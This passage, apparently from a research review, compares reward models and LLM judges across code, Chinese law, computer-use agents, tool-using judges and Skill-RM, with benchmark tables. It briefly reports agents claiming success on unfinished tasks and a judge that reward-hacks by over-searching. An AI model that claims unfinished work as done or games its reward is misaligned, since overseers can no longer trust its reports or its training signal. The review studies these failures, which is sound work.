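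The claim about subjects has weaker support, because the ranking of judges changes from field to field. The evidence on stated criteria is mixed, and a test on code shows why.

### Code: criteria beyond correctness

In general benchmarks, the code pairs mostly test whether a reward model can tell which of two short Python solutions is correct. In *Themis* (2026), Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš present a broader benchmark, with about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages. It also covers speed, memory use, readability and security. Many pairs come from GitHub, where a developer's accepted change provides a worse and a better version of the same file.

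| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| NVIDIA's 32B principle model | 79.3 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| Themis-RM, 0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Themis-RM, 8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

The best existing reward models choose the better program in about two thirds to three quarters of the pairs that test something other than correctness, so Paul and colleagues are too harsh in calling existing models largely unusable for anything but correctness. But a good score on correctness clearly doesn't carry over to other criteria. The team trained its own scalar models, Themis, on over 350,000 code pairs. Many of these pairs came from the same GitHub pipeline as the benchmark, though from other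 repositories and earlier dates, so familiarity with this kind of data explains part of the models' lead.

Themis-RM takes the criterion as a written instruction. The 8B version averaged 89.8% with the matching criterion and 88.2% with an instruction that listed all five criteria. A version trained without written criteria reached 87.9%, so the instructions added only about two points. The training pairs mattered far more, since a version trained only on correctness pairs scored 58.8% on speed and 62.3% on readability. This suggests a reward model applies a stated criterion well mainly when its training included examples of that criterion.

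### Chinese law: a reversed ranking

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers on Chinese law, on tasks that range from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal training wrote rubrics from reference answers. A program or a language model scored the candidate answers, and a person then confirmed each preference. In a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with each other 79% of the time, so small differences between the top judges' scores mean little.

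The table compares legal accuracy with the general scores that Chen and colleagues collected. RM-Bench is the closer comparison, because it also uses pairs.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Legal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | 81.1 | 89.8 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.9 | 73.1 | 74.6 |

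Skywork's Llama version scored 22 points lower on law than on RM-Bench. It led the Qwen3 version by 10 points on RM-Bench but trailed it by 7 on law. Both were trained on the same preference pairs, so the base model is the likely cause of the reversal. Qwen3 may handle Chinese better, and the law benchmark can't distinguish weakness in law from weakness in Chinese.

Claude Opus 4.7 led with 86.9%, and general models took the top 14 places. Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are the safest choice for legal judging. But most of those 14 are much larger than the trained reward models. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model beat a prompted Qwen3-8B by 2.4 points.

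They also trained legal reward models on up to 39,000 pairs, with mixed results. Training on all the pairs raised the accuracy of a generative judge built on Qwen3-8B from 75.7% to 79.0%, while a scalar model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on the same pairs reached 73.0%. Qwen3-8B without this training did better than either when given a reference answer, reaching 82.3%. But on the older Qwen2.5-7B, scalar training on 6,000 pairs raised accuracy from 65.8% to 73.0%, more than a reference answer did.

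Reference answers helped all five general judges tested with them. GPT-5.2 improved from 80.5% to 88.7% overall, and from 78.9% to 93.9% on legal decisions such as predicting a sentence. The test favours this method because the annotators wrote their rubrics from the same references. On legal writing, where many documents can be good, references lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5. Asking judges to write their own rubrics first changed overall accuracy by between −8.8 and +1.3 points.

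### Computer-use agents: claims of success

A legal answer is all on the page, but much of the evidence for judging an agent is elsewhere. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transcript may omit the state of files, databases and web pages. An agent may write that it saved an invoice in the right folder, but a judge has to check the folder to confirm it. Runs are also long, and a wrong click at step 12 may spoil a task that still looks complete at step 80.

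*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models, which process both text and images, as judges of such runs. Its benchmark has 1,019 runs of up to 100 steps on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each model received the agent's reasoning and actions from every step and the last five screenshots, but had no tools.

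Because 57% of the runs failed, the researchers report balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of successes accepted} + \text{share of failures caught}\big).$$

A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. The last column covers 284 hard runs, most of which had divided the annotators.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, hard runs |
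|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.7 | 87.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 69.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 84.0 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 82.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 73.0 | 50.2 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 61.9 |

Most judges were too lenient, though Claude Haiku 4.5 was too strict. Across all judges, accepting a failed run was three times as common as rejecting a successful one. Among the strongest judges, it was about twice as common. Lenient errors are especially harmful in reinforcement learning because they reward an agent for declaring success without finishing the task.

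Judges relied heavily on the agent's own text. Removing it lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Choosing different screenshots changed only 5–7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with random sampling. Sun and colleagues suggest that confident closing claims mislead the judges. Their test supports this only in part, since removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its list of actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. The text is also the only record of most early steps.

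The researchers trained OS-Shepherd-9B on about 97,000 examples on whose verdicts several strong judges had agreed. Training raised the share of failures caught from 59.9% for the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, to 86.0%, but lowered the share of successes accepted from 98.9% to 86.6%. The main advantage is cost. A modest reinforcement learning run with 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

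### Judges that search and calculate

A judge with tools can sometimes find evidence that is missing from the transcript, which better reading alone can't do. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B judge to search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before choosing between two long answers. To make training pairs, they had a language model answer each question twice, once with a source document and once without, and assumed that the answer written with the document was better.

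The training reward combines the verdict with the choice of tools:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \text{sign}(R_{\text{verdict}}) \cdot \lambda \cdot R_{\text{tool}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a correct verdict earns 1, or 1.5 if the judge also chose a suitable tool. A wrong verdict earns 0, however well the judge searched. Without the tool bonus, the judge stopped searching and guessed. Rewarding tool use even after wrong verdicts made the judge search far too much, which is a case of reward hacking by the judge itself.

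OpenReward chose the better answer in 91.3% of pairs made the same way as its training data. RM-R1, further trained on the same data but without tools, reached 68.0%, which is good evidence that searching helped. But these pairs suit a search tool unusually well, because one answer in each was written with access to a source and the other without. On two ordinary preference benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, barely ahead of the 7B Reward Reasoning Model at 78.1%. Hu and colleagues also used OpenReward to select DPO pairs for a 7B policy. The policy's average on three knowledge tests rose from 45.9% to 48.0%, compared with 47.1% when RM-R1 selected the pairs.

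*AgentV-RL* (2026) applies the idea to mathematics, with a judge that can run Python while it checks a solution. Its 4B judge picked a correct answer for 53.3% of the problems in the AIME 2024 competition when choosing among 128 answers to each, compared with 36.7% for an ordinary Qwen3-4B reasoning judge. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is five problems. On easy school mathematics, the gap was about one percentage point.

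Tools don't always help a judge. On three common benchmarks, You et al. compared five judges that gather evidence or carry out explicit checks, and found uneven gains. These benchmarks mostly test preferences between finished texts, and judging those often requires no outside evidence.

### Skill-RM: one judge with a folder of instructions

Skill-RM uses a general language model as its judge, with no extra training. The method is based on agent skills, which are folders of instructions and files that a model opens when needed for a task. The judge first sees the request, the answers and a short description of the skill. If it loads the skill, it receives a procedure for judging and can open a general rubric, advice on avoiding bias or rules for weighing evidence. It can also run short Python checks, such as counting the words in an answer that has a length limit.

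The judge is designed to record an observation and an assessment for every criterion, but the general instruction file requires only a verdict, a confidence level, the resources used and a short reason. Developers therefore get a less detailed audit trail than the design specifies.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method with the same judge, Qwen3.5-27B.

| What the judge received | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
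|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging prompt | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| The same, with all general resources pasted in | 77.7 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| General and item-specific resources pasted in | 84.6 | 74.9 | 86.6 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary prompt and Python | 82.7 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
| Skill-RM | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Skill-RM with item-specific resources | 86.0 | 91.5 | 89.7 | 89.1 |

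Pasting everything into the prompt made the judge worse, and Python alone didn't help. The gain came from letting the judge open resources as needed. The item-specific resources can include evidence about the correct answer, so the last row isn't comparable with judges that see only the request and answers. All the judges ran with their thinking mode turned off, so part of Skill-RM's gain may come from the extra steps it takes before a verdict.

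Skill-RM also raised the averages of the three other Qwen3.5 models tested, from 60.8 to 66.2 for the 9B model, from 80.2 to 82.2 for the 35B model and from 76.1 to 84.1 for the 122B model. Item-specific resources slightly lowered the 9B model's average, perhaps because a small model is worse at choosing what to use.

For instruction following, the researchers wrote a separate skill that breaks a request into individual constraints. The skill raised Qwen3.5-27B's rank correlation on IF-RewardBench from 0.411 to 0.524. The gain supports the claim about stated criteria, but it required a procedure written for this type of task.

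They then used the judge to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO. In one set of runs, the judge compared each new answer with a fixed answer from the starting policy, and the reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the main run, the reward was the share of constraints an answer met, so meeting three out of four earned 0.75.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AdvancedIF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
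| Comparison, ordinary prompt | 75.8 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 40.7 |
| Comparison, ordinary prompt and Python | 81.0 | 25.5 | 22.8 | 43.1 |
| Comparison, Skill-RM with a checklist | 82.8 | 26.5 | 25.1 | 44.8 |
| The same, with checking code in the prompt | 84.7 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 45.6 |
| The same, with checking code as a skill resource | 82.1 | 27.2 | 23.9 | 44.4 |
| Share of constraints met, full Skill-RM | 84.8 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 45.9 |

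With the same judge model and starting policy, the skill produced a clearly better policy than an ordinary prompt. Python alone gave more than half of that gain, presumably because code can check many of these constraints, although it had not helped on the general benchmarks. Putting the checking code in the prompt worked slightly better than offering it through the skill. This is the reverse of the benchmark result, but differences of about a point could be chance.

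VerIF, a rival method that uses the same training prompts, averaged 44.7, so the full system's lead is small. The full system also takes a lot of compute, since its judge needed 16 GPUs, twice as many as training the 8B policy did.

### One general judge or a routed system

One way to cover many fields is to use a single general judge and expect it to improve with each new base model. The legal results support this, since the strongest general models beat every specialist. But a newer or larger model isn't always a better judge. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 7.8 points more than the 122B model, which uses only 10 billion of its parameters at a time, and on law it scored below the older Qwen3-14B.

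The alternative is to route each task to a suitable scorer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes a system that sends tasks with checkable results to task-specific verifiers. For other prompts, a generative judge compares each answer with a fixed reference, and for research reports, a rubric judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. *StructVRM* (2025) routes by question type, using a rule for multiple-choice questions and a trained model for open-ended or multi-part ones, where an answer can be partly right. Mixing scorers is practical with GRPO because scorers for different prompts don't need a common scale.

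Specialist models have clear advantages where developers can collect suitable training data. The 0.6B Themis model beat the 70B Athene model on every code criterion except correctness, and OS-Shepherd-9B came within four points of the best judge's balanced accuracy at a small fraction of the price. The legal experiments show that specialist data doesn't guarantee these advantages.

The 8B Themis model trained on all five criteria beat each single-criterion version on that version's own criterion. On readability, it scored 86.1% to the single-criterion model's 71.1%. It had more training data, but the result gives no reason to build a separate model for every criterion. Merging the five single-criterion models into one lowered the average to 77.1%.

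Choosing the right judge for each case is harder than choosing one for each type of task. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the top three judges gained only about a point over the best single judge. On 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but this is weak evidence of what a real router could achieve, because a pool of one judge that accepts everything and one that rejects everything would score 100% by the same measure.

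The ablations support routing each task by the evidence it needs: a rule or reference where the answer is known, code where a program can test the answer, and search where the facts lie outside the text. A single general judge can do much of this, as Skill-RM does when it decides which resources to open. None of these studies compared a single general judge with a routed system by training the same policy with each on a mixture of fields, so it is unclear which would produce the better model for the same computation.
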